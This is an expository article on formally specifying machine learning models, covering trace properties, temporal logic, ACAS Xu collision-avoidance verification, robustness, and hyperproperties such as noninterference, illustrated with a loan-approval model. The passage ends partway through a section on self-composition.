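# Formal specification of machine learning models: trace properties, hyperproperties and statistical properties

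## What it means to specify a learned model

A formal specification states what a system must do in a language with exact grammar and meaning, so that a given system either satisfies the specification or does not. In the late 1940s, Alan Turing noticed that programs were easier to reason about when annotated with properties that should hold at particular points (van Lamsweerde, 2000, *Formal Specification*). By the late 1960s, computer scientists had techniques for proving that a program agreed with such annotations. Chip designers now routinely rely on formal methods, the family of techniques that grew up around these specifications, according to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016).

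This tradition is hard to apply to machine learning. A learned model follows rules that a training procedure has adjusted until the model does well on examples, rather than rules written by a person. People also tend to use learned models when they cannot write down the right answer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an animal classifier. A correct one would recognise dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but anyone able to define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. People can often specify more modest properties, for instance that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label, or that an applicant's gender should not affect a credit decision.

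Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defines a formal specification language as a notation, a universe of objects it can describe, and a precise rule for which objects satisfy which sentences. English does not qualify, because an English sentence can have several meanings. On this account, a program can be correct or incorrect only relative to a specification.

### Specification, verification and testing

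Formal verification takes three inputs: a mathematical description of the system, a mathematical description of its environment, and the property to check. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry illustrate this with a car that brakes automatically. The system is the car, including its camera, the neural network that detects obstacles in the camera's images, and the brake controller. The environment is everything else that could matter, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and the driver. The property is that whenever the car is moving, its distance from any other object stays above a fixed minimum. The verifier outputs yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which here would be a run in which the car gets too close to an object.

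The environment is easy to overlook, but a proof that a system meets its specification holds only for the environment it assumes. For example, if the proof assumes a road with no cyclists, it does not show that the system behaves correctly around them.

Specifying a system means writing the property down. Verifying it means establishing that it has the property on every input the environment allows, whereas testing means running it on some of those inputs and checking the results. Even a simple machine can have far too many inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but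 nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

Logic has two symbols for this, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). If *f* is the system, *X* the set of inputs that the environment allows, and ψ the condition on outputs, the verifier has to settle whether

∀*x* ∈ *X*: ψ(*f*(*x*))

This is false exactly when ∃*x* ∈ *X*: ¬ψ(*f*(*x*)), where ¬ means "not". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification tools for neural networks usually work on this negated form. They search for a violating input, and if the search proves that none exists, the property holds. Testing also looks for a violating input, but it may miss one that exists.

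Formal verification does not protect against a badly chosen specification. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that, for every input list, the output be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies that requirement, and a verifier will prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of a narrower property than the one requested as "worthless but passes every check".

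In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to build a formal specification for each of 500 real software issues, and evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on fixing them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples to the specification. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Like the specification in the sorting example, the faulty ones usually constrained only part of the required behaviour.

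### Why a loss function or a test set is not a specification

A learned model is a function *f* that takes a description *x* of some case and returns an output, and whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters, often millions of them. Training needs examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ), each a case with its right answer, and a loss function ℓ, which converts a prediction and a right answer into a penalty. The training procedure looks for parameters that make the average penalty small:

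(1/*m*) · [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₘ), *y*ₘ)]

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the same formula with an extra term that favours simpler functions.

A specification separates models that satisfy it from models that violate it. The loss that training optimises only assigns each model a number, so it needs a threshold to become a specification. Requiring the average loss over some population to stay below 0.3, for example, would be a valid formal specification. It would be of little use to a bank's customers or regulators, however, because many good predictions can offset a terrible one in an average.

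A low loss also does not guarantee that a model meets other requirements. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Its four specifications express physical common sense, such as that stronger shaking should not lower the predicted risk. A model trained without extra constraints violated all four. In one counterexample, it gave an almost flat site, with a slope of 0.05%, a 54% chance of spreading, although the training data contained no spreading at such sites. A model with all four input features constrained to act in the physically sensible direction satisfied three of the specifications but still violated the other.

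A test set is a list of cases with right answers that the developers hold back from training. Read literally as a specification, it would require the listed answer in each listed case and allow any output elsewhere. A lookup table could meet that requirement, but hardly any useful model does, because useful models make some mistakes. In practice, developers average over the test set to get the share of right answers, and treat a high share as success. Yet labelled data is often the only specification of correct behaviour that a learned model has, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry observe.

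This freedom also exists in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) covers training pipelines in fields including medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Each pipeline could produce many models that scored equally well on held-out data but could behave very differently in use. The differences may not show in the data at all. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites an experiment by Anders and colleagues in which two credit-scoring models gave identical predictions on every data point, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

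How much this matters for individuals probably varies by case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied risk scores for prison inmates and found that similarly accurate models agreed about individuals much more often than worst-case theory suggests. This is only partly reassuring, because models that agree with one another can all break the same rule.

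A high average is also limited evidence of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Even the stricter score covers a finite list of questions, so it does not show that a model is correct for all inputs.

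### A model that approves or denies loans

Lending makes a convenient running example, because one fairly simple model attracts requirements of quite different kinds. Suppose a bank has a learned model *f* that takes an applicant's details and returns "approve" or "deny", and that the bank wants the following:

- The no-income rule: the model denies every applicant who has no income.
- The more-income rule: more income never turns an approval into a denial.
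- The similar-rates rule: the model approves two groups of applicants, A and B, at similar rates.

The no-income rule is the easiest to formalise. Researchers who verify neural networks commonly write a specification as a pair, a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and ask whether every input that meets the one produces an output that meets the other; *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has a compact definition. Here the input condition is "no income" and the output condition is "deny":

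∀*x* ∈ *X*: income(*x*) = 0 ⇒ *f*(*x*) = deny

where ⇒ means "implies". A single approved applicant with no income refutes it, which makes it what computer security calls a trace property.

For the more-income rule the bank has to consider two applications together:

∀*x*, *x*′ ∈ *X*: if *x* and *x*′ differ only in income, income(*x*′) > income(*x*) and *f*(*x*) = approve, then *f*(*x*′) = approve

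No single decision can violate this requirement. If the bank knows only that the model denied an applicant who earns 40,000 a year, it has no evidence of a violation. It has that evidence if the model also approves the same application with an income of 30,000. Requirements that compare runs in this way are hyperproperties.

The similar-rates rule needs data about a population. The figures below are invented, and they include whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real bank would not know.

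| Invented test data | All applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 600 | 330 | 270 |
| Approved | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 450 | 270 | 180 |

The model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It decides correctly for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, approving 450 who would repay and denying 350 who would not. Every decision in the table could look defensible in isolation, and the gap between the groups would remain. The gap is not visible in any single applicant's file or in any pair of files.

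To state the rule exactly, the bank needs probability. A distribution *D* gives every possible applicant a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the probability of approval is the total weight of the applicants whom the model approves. (For continuous quantities such as income, the weights attach to ranges instead of single values.) Within group A, the calculation uses only that group's weights, rescaled so that they again add up to 1. Write P for probability, a vertical bar for "given that", and ε for the largest gap that the bank will tolerate, say five percentage points. The rule becomes

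| P(*f*(*x*) = approve | *x* in A) − P(*f*(*x*) = approve | *x* in B) | ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from *D*

where the outermost bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of sign. The 60% and 40% in the table are only estimates of these probabilities. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample, chance accounts for an error of about six points either way in the gap, so a true gap of five points or less is very unlikely and the model almost certainly breaks the rule.

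The bank must now also describe the environment in more detail. For the no-income and more-income rules, it only had to say which applications are possible, but now it must also say how common each kind is. The textbook chapter *Classification* treats this as a significant step, because a distribution is fixed while a human population changes over time, sometimes quickly. A model that approves both groups at similar rates this year could fail to do so next year, even if the model stays the same, because different people apply.

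Formal languages differ in whether they can express such a rule. Bollig defines a logic for neural networks with "for all", "there exists", linear arithmetic and a symbol for the network's output. This logic can express the no-income and more-income rules if the application is a list of numbers, but its grammar has no symbol for probability.

A lending model can satisfy all three rules and still be bad. A model that denies everybody satisfies them because it denies applicants with no income, has no approvals that extra income could turn into denials, and approves both groups at the same rate, zero. On the invented data, it would wrongly deny the 600 people who would repay. Specifications of learned models are nearly always partial in this way, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that research on verifying such models has concentrated on a narrow set of properties.

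Which requirements on learned models can a formal language express, and what kind of property is each one? Why, even in 2026, do people so seldom use a formal language to write requirements on whole populations, such as the similar-rates rule?

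## Trace properties: requirements on one execution

The easiest requirements to handle are those that a single execution can break, such as the bank's no-income rule. Computer scientists developed the theory of these requirements for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side and may never stop. The theory also applies to classifiers, which are a very simple case because they take one input and return one output.

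### Traces, safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe an execution as an infinite sequence of states, s₀s₁s₂…, in which each state results from the previous one by a single step of the program. If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever, so that finite and infinite runs have the same form. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a sequence a trace, and a set of traces a trace property. They model a system as the set *T* of all traces it can produce. The system satisfies the trace property *P* (a set here, not a probability) when

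*T* ⊆ *P*

which means that every trace in *T* is also in *P*. A system that satisfies *P* continues to do so if its developers remove some of its behaviours, because a smaller *T* still fits inside *P*.

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that two processes never use a shared file at the same time. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, for example that the program finishes. Engineers use "safety" more broadly. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that safety requirements in industry can include reaching a target state, which a computer scientist would class as liveness.

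Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact by looking at when a violation becomes irreparable. Write *t*[..*i*] for the beginning of a trace *t*, up to and including position *i*. Let *a* stand for any finite sequence of states and *u* for any infinite one, and write *au* for *a* followed by *u*. Then

*P* is a safety property if ∀*t* ∉ *P* ∃*i* ∀*u*: *t*[..*i*]*u* ∉ *P*

*P* is a liveness property if ∀*a* ∃*u*: *au* ∈ *P*

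Under the first definition, every trace that violates the property reaches a point after which no continuation can make it satisfy the property. Under the second, any finite beginning can be extended to a trace that satisfies the property. The continuation *u* can be any sequence of states, even one that the system cannot produce.

Someone reading a finite log can prove that a system broke a safety property, but never that it broke a liveness property, because the required event might still have happened after the log ended.

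### Two rules from computer security

Clarkson and Schneider give a rule against leaking data: the system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. As a set of traces, this is

{ *t* : there are no positions *i* < *j* with a file read in *t*[*i*] and a network write in *t*[*j*] }

Suppose a trace begins with a start-up state, a file read, a calculation and a network write. These four states violate the rule against writing to the network after reading a file. Nothing the system does afterwards can undo the write, so the rule is a safety property. The rule allows a trace in which the write comes before the read and no later write occurs. Developers can impose rules of this form on AI agents, for example to restrict what an agent may send after it has opened a confidential document.

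Their other example is guaranteed service, under which every request eventually gets a response:

{ *t* : for every *i* with a request in *t*[*i*], there is a *j* > *i* such that *t*[*j*] completes the response to that request }

The requirement that every request is eventually answered is a liveness property. Any finite beginning of a trace contains only finitely many unanswered requests, so one can always continue it by answering them one after another and adding no new ones. Even an hour without a reply does not violate the requirement.

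Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, a robot that must stay in the corridor until it reaches its charger can fail by leaving too early, which violates safety, or by staying there forever without reaching the charger, which violates liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but an elementary argument also works.

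For any trace property *P*, let *Safe* be the set of traces whose finite beginnings can each be extended to some trace in *P*. If a trace is not in *Safe*, one of its finite beginnings cannot be extended to a trace in *P*, so no trace with that beginning is in *Safe*. *Safe* is therefore a safety property, and it contains *P*.

Now let *Live* contain all of *P* plus every trace outside *Safe*. To see that it is a liveness property, take any finite beginning *a*. If *a* can continue to a trace in *P*, that trace is in *Live*. If it cannot, every continuation of *a* is outside *Safe*, and therefore in *Live*. Any trace in both *Safe* and *Live* must be in *P*, because the only other traces in *Live* are outside *Safe*. Hence *P* = *Safe* ∩ *Live*.

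The theorem is useful mainly because safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the bad thing. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the good thing happens and that cannot decrease forever. Alpern and Schneider also showed that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, but this decomposition does not help with verification. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a mechanical way to construct the safety and liveness parts of properties that a certain type of finite automaton can recognise.

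### Temporal logic

Set notation becomes clumsy for longer rules. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a more compact language whose formulas are true or false of a single trace. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

- □*p*: *p* holds now and in every later state ("always").
- ◇*p*: *p* holds now or in some later state ("eventually").
- X*p*: *p* holds in the next state.
- *p* U *q*: *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before that ("until").

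The robot's rule is corridor U charger. The rule against leaking data becomes

□(read ⇒ X□¬write)

or, in words, whenever the system reads a file, it never writes to the network from the next state onwards. Guaranteed service looks even simpler:

□(request ⇒ ◇response)

Sogokon and colleagues describe this pattern as a very common kind of specification. It is weaker than Clarkson and Schneider's version, in which each response belongs to a particular request. If ten customers ask a question and the system answers only the last one, the LTL formula is still true. Numbering the requests and writing □(requestₖ ⇒ X◇responseₖ) for each number *k* fixes this, but only if there is a fixed supply of numbers and the system uses each one once.

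LTL can express that a robot will reach a room, but not that it will always be able to, because that depends on which other runs exist. LTL also counts steps instead of measuring time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a related language for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and its operators can have time limits. With time in seconds, □(request ⇒ ◇[0,10] response) requires a response within ten seconds of each request.

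The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because the violation is final after ten seconds without a response. For most practical purposes this is an improvement, since a customer can never observe a violation of a requirement that has no deadline.

### What counts as a trace of a learned model

For a classifier without memory, a trace is one input with its output, (*x*, *f*(*x*)). To fit the general definition, one can treat this pair as the input followed by the output repeated forever. The classifier performs a fixed number of operations and so always finishes, which means no separate liveness requirement is needed. Every trace property of such a classifier is a rule about which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

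A recurrent network processes a sequence item by item and keeps an internal memory, so its trace is a sequence of states. Seshia and colleagues recommend temporal logic for specifying requirements on such traces. For example, a hospital might require a network that monitors a patient's heartbeat to raise an alarm within five beats of an irregularity.

When a network controls a system, the relevant trace usually includes that system. Each network output changes the system, which changes the network's next input. A trace is one run of this whole loop, and the network computes only part of each step.

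### Conditions on inputs and outputs

The no-income rule already had the standard form for a single use of a network, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output:

∀*x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ post(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The postcondition may mention the input as well as the output, as a specification of sorting must.

The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first computed a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. They then trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, and these together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the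 lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and built a tool to check them. Property 3 is about an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition is as follows:

| Input | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead |
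| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians (about 178°) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network advises a turn. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under eight hours of computing.

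At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn of three degrees per second would barely change the course in that time. A network could therefore satisfy property 3 and still give all its warnings far too late.

Two other results show that a counterexample can reveal a fault in either the network or the specification. Property 8 restricts the advice when the aircraft are at very different heights and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. Its counterexample exposed a discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the specification was at fault. The failures were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

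Checking such properties has become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' tool ran out of time on property 7 and on four networks for property 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools, which includes 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with one of the ten properties. Three tools decided all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per pairing. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

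Preconditions for neural networks usually give each input variable its own range, as in the table above. The 2026 study *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* found that the lookup tables satisfied a property that also relates the two aircraft's speeds to each other. This is still a trace property because both speeds belong to the same input.

### The whole loop can fail

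None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whether they do by specifying the complete loop. Each trace is a sequence of states one second apart, starting when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet from each other. The bad thing is a near mid-air collision, where the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and are no longer separated vertically. In LTL, the requirement is □¬collision.

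Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that immediately follows all advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, but their method still found collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks steered it back.

Random testing could easily have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. An earlier evaluation of the system had also used 1.5 million simulated encounters.

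One proof of safety succeeded, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covers a modified system that rounds its inputs to a grid, and does not automatically carry over to the original networks. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

One can also work from the loop to the network. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and colleagues use the physics of flight to derive input-output properties that guarantee the safety of the whole loop. They contrast this with checking only that intuitive properties hold. The derivation is feasible partly because the networks receive distances, angles and speeds, the same quantities that define a collision.

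### Robustness around one input

Since nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show a stop sign, researchers often start from one picture *x*₀ whose correct label *y*₀ is known, and require the model to give that label to all pictures close to it:

∀*x*: ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *y*₀

In this requirement, called local robustness, ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ is the distance between *x* and *x*₀, often measured as the largest change in any single pixel value, and δ is the largest distance that counts as close.

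*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines a failure of local robustness as a changed input *x*\* that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, is close enough to *x*₀, and changes the model's behaviour in a specified way. The model is locally robust at *x*₀ if no input meets all three constraints. The first constraint lets the specifier exclude meaningless noise and allow only realistic changes, such as changes in brightness.

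Local robustness is a trace property when the picture *x*₀ and the label *y*₀ are fixed. The formula is then an ordinary precondition and postcondition, and it is refuted by a single nearby picture to which the model gives a label other than *y*₀.

Many definitions, including that of Katz and colleagues, replace the correct label with the model's own answer:

∀*x*: ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀)

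If a model must give a slightly altered input the same label as the original, one output is not enough to show a violation. When the model labels an altered stop sign "yield", we also need to know how it labelled the original sign. Strictly speaking, the requirement therefore compares two executions. In practice, a verifier can run the model once on the original input *x*₀ and treat the resulting label as a constant, so that it only has to check single runs. But the specification then depends on the model, and the developers have to recompute it after retraining.

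A model can also satisfy the second version and fail the first. The second version requires only consistency, so a model that labels every road sign "yield" satisfies it everywhere but fails the first version at every stop sign. If the second version has to hold around every possible input, it becomes a form of global robustness, which compares runs and is not a trace property.

Local robustness is hard to achieve even for models trained to have it. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, a leading verifier could prove that the label stayed correct for only 66.0% of them. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. Each proof covers only images close to one test picture, so the proofs don't apply to a new photograph that is not close to any of those pictures.

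### From the car to its vision network

The car that brakes automatically has a clear specification as a whole. Seshia and colleagues write it in signal temporal logic, here with □ for "always":

□(moving ⇒ dist(*x*_car, *x*_env) > Δ)

Here Δ is the fixed minimum distance. The requirement is a safety property of the loop formed by the car and its surroundings.

The formula does not specify which answers the neural network that detects obstacles may give to each camera image, because whether an answer is acceptable also depends on the car's speed, brakes and controller, and on the network's answers to later images. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in one image. If the car is parked, or the pedestrian is 200 metres away and the network detects them in the next image, the formula remains true. If the pedestrian is ten metres in front of a fast car, the same mistake may make the formula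 false.

Requiring the network to be right about every image would require a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian, which is as hard to write as a definition of which images show a dog. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on the network's inputs from the requirement on the whole car, but these constraints only indicate where to search for counterexamples, not what the network should do.

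Specifying the scene instead of the pixels partly avoids the problem. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition uses a generator, a network that produces a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form a single network whose inputs are the true distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The specification is then easy to write, because it only requires the estimate to be close to the true distance. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 tasks, and in 12 of them the requirement failed. Even where it holds, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera will produce others.

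## Hyperproperties: requirements that compare executions

If a program has one secret bit *h* and one public output bit *l*, each trace is a pair (*h*, *l*), and four traces are possible: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A program that always outputs 0 has the traces (0, 0) and (1, 0), and one that always outputs 1 has the traces (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither reveals anything about the secret. A trace property that accepts both programs must contain all four traces, so it also accepts the program *l* := *h*, which copies the secret to the output and has the traces (0, 0) and (1, 1).

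Secrecy is therefore not a trace property. Whether the trace (1, 1) reveals the secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been 0, which is part of a different trace.

In 1982 the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer introduced the classic definition of noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Security researchers therefore call secret data "high" and public data "low". The same definition can describe protection against tampering if untrusted inputs replace the secret ones.

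### Sets of sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory of such requirements, which they first presented in 2008. They still model a system as the set *T* of its traces, but a requirement is now a set *H* of such sets, which they call a hyperproperty. Each member of *H* is one complete system that the requirement allows. A system satisfies *H* when

*T* ∈ *H*

whereas it satisfies a trace property *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*.

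Every trace property *P* has an equivalent hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift and write [*P*]. The lift contains exactly the systems that satisfy *P*. These systems are the subsets of *P*, so [*P*] is the powerset of *P*.

Most hyperproperties are not lifts. The four traces of the one-bit program give 2⁴ = 16 trace properties, and hence 16 lifts, but 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hyperproperties.

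A hyperproperty is any requirement that depends only on which traces a system has. This definition is too general to help with writing down or checking a particular requirement.

### A test for trace properties

A requirement can mention several executions and still be a trace property in disguise. To find out, one can check two features that every powerset of a set *P* has:

- **Subsets:** if *T* ⊆ *P*, then every part of *T* is also inside *P*. Removing traces from an allowed system leaves an allowed system.
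- **Unions:** if *T*₁ ⊆ *P* and *T*₂ ⊆ *P*, then *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ⊆ *P*. Pooling the traces of allowed systems gives an allowed system.

The two features together are also sufficient. Suppose that *H* allows at least one system and is closed under subsets and under unions of any number of systems. Let *P* be the union of all the systems in *H*. Then *P* is in *H* by closure under unions, and every subset of *P* is in *H* by closure under subsets. Every system in *H* is also a subset of *P*, so *H* contains exactly the subsets of *P* and is therefore the lift of *P*.

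A requirement can be closed under subsets without being a trace property. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a study of secure compilers, gives an example with three traces, in which the allowed systems are ∅, {*t*₁}, {*t*₂}, {*t*₃} and {*t*₂, *t*₃}. Every subset of an allowed system is allowed. But a trace property that allows {*t*₁} and {*t*₂} must also allow {*t*₁, *t*₂}, which is not allowed here, so no trace property expresses this requirement.

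The bank's more-income rule, that more income never turns an approval into a denial, fails the test in the same way. Suppose one model approves everyone who earns at least 20,000 a year and denies everyone else, and a second model does the same with a threshold of 50,000. Each model satisfies the rule. But the pooled traces include the first model's approval of an applicant who earns 30,000 and the second model's denial of the same applicant with an income of 40,000, and these two decisions together violate the rule.

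A real model can break the more-income rule using only decisions from the pool, even if the pooled system does not count as one because it both approves and denies the applicant with 30,000. Suppose a third model copies the generous one for incomes below 35,000 and the cautious one for all others. It approves the applicant at 30,000 and denies the same applicant at 40,000. If the rule were a trace property, it would contain every trace of the generous and cautious models, and the third model would have to satisfy it because all its traces come from those two. An auditor who examines decisions one at a time therefore cannot enforce the rule.

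### Observational determinism, generalized noninterference and mean response time

Noninterference has many variants, because systems differ in how much randomness they show and attackers differ in what they can see. Observational determinism is among the strictest. It requires that a system look deterministic to a low user:

OD = { *T* : ∀*t*, *t*′ ∈ *T*: *t*[0] =_L *t*′[0] ⇒ *t* ≈_L *t*′ }

Here =_L means that two states look the same to a low user, and ≈_L means that two whole traces do. Any two executions that start out looking the same must keep looking the same. Clarkson and Schneider's formalisation ignores how long each state lasts and treats a trace that gets stuck as equal to one that continues. A program can therefore satisfy it and still leak a secret by failing to finish.

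Many systems make choices that have nothing to do with secrets, for example about which of several processes runs next. Observational determinism forbids such choices whenever a low user can see their effects. Generalized noninterference permits them:

GNI = { *T* : ∀*t*₁, *t*₂ ∈ *T* ∃*t*₃ ∈ *T*: *t*₃ has the high inputs of *t*₁ and the low inputs and outputs of *t*₂ }

In other words, whatever a low user sees must be compatible with every possible series of secret inputs.

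A conference that reviews papers shows the difference between the two. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, consider a reviewer who may see the reviews and decisions for their own papers but not for others. They checked three ways in which the editor could decide:

- If the editor always takes the most favourable recommendation that a paper received, both requirements hold.
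- If the editor picks any one of the paper's recommendations, the decision can differ between two executions with the same visible reviews. This violates the strict requirement, but generalized noninterference still holds, because the secret reviews have no influence.
- If the editor may also pick from the recommendations for other papers, generalized noninterference fails too. A reviewer could see a paper rejected although none of its own reviews recommended rejection, and infer something about reviews they were not allowed to read.

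Clarkson and Schneider's third example comes from service contracts rather than secrecy. A provider promises that the mean response time over all executions will be at most one second:

RT = { *T* : mean(⋃ respTimes(*t*) for all *t* ∈ *T*) ≤ 1 }

where respTimes(*t*) is the set of response times in the trace *t*. A limit on the mean within each execution would be a trace property, but then a single rare, slow execution would break the contract. The limit over all executions already fails the subset half of the test. If a system has one slow execution and many fast ones, removing the fast ones can push the mean above one second.

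Taken literally, the formula collects the response times in a set, which contains each distinct value only once. If a service answers a thousand requests in 0.1 seconds each and one request in 5 seconds, the set is {0.1, 5} and its mean is 2.55 seconds, although the average wait is about 0.1 seconds. Calculating the average wait requires knowing how often each response time occurs, which in general means adding a probability distribution. Clarkson and Schneider also leave open how to define the mean when there are infinitely many response times.

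### What a finite set of observations can refute

A safety property is one whose every violation shows up in a finite part of one trace. To extend this idea, Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system from outside and may restart it at any time. After a while this observer has a finite set *M* of finite traces. Write *M* ≤ *T* if every trace in *M* is the beginning of some trace in *T*. Then

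*H* is hypersafety if ∀*T* ∉ *H* ∃*M* ≤ *T* ∀*T*′: *M* ≤ *T*′ ⇒ *T*′ ∉ *H*

*H* is hyperliveness if ∀*M* ∃*T*: *M* ≤ *T* and *T* ∈ *H*

If a system violates a hypersafety requirement, some finite set of observations proves it, and no further behaviour can undo the violation. Any finite set of observations is consistent with some system that satisfies a given hyperliveness requirement. A hypersafety requirement is *k*-safety if at most *k* traces are always enough to prove a violation.

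| Requirement | Class | Evidence that proves a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No-income rule | 1-safety | One approved applicant without income |
| More-income rule | 2-safety | An approval, and a denial of the same applicant with more income |
| Observational determinism | 2-safety | Two executions that start out looking the same and then differ |
| Never output all *k* shares of a split secret | *k*-safety | Up to *k* executions that together output every share |
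| Generalized noninterference | Hyperliveness | No finite set of observations |
| Mean response time | Hyperliveness | No finite set of observations |

The split secret in the table is an example of a standard security technique that divides a secret into *k* shares, which reveal it only when combined. If the rule must hold for every *k* at once, it is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of traces is enough to prove every violation.

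Generalized noninterference is hyperliveness because the third trace it requires might exist but not have been observed yet. A limit on mean response time is hyperliveness for a similar reason: however slow the observed executions are, the system might have others with enough quick responses to bring the mean down. Someone who has only a log of executions can therefore never prove that a system violates such a requirement, but someone who has the program can, by working out all of its traces.

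Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness requirement, just as every trace property combines safety and liveness. The elementary proof for trace properties also works for hyperproperties if finite sets of observations replace finite beginnings. Their example is a medical records system that must keep records confidential and must eventually notify patients when someone reads their records. Confidentiality is a hypersafety requirement if it is defined as observational determinism, and notification is a liveness requirement.

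### Running copies side by side

Ordinary verification tools examine one trace at a time, so they cannot directly check a requirement about pairs of traces. Self-composition makes this possible by joining several copies of a system into one larger system. Each trace of the larger system contains one trace from each copy.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give a program that leaks its secret *h* through the public variable *l*. It fits on two lines:

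```
if h = 0 then l := 1
else l := 0
```

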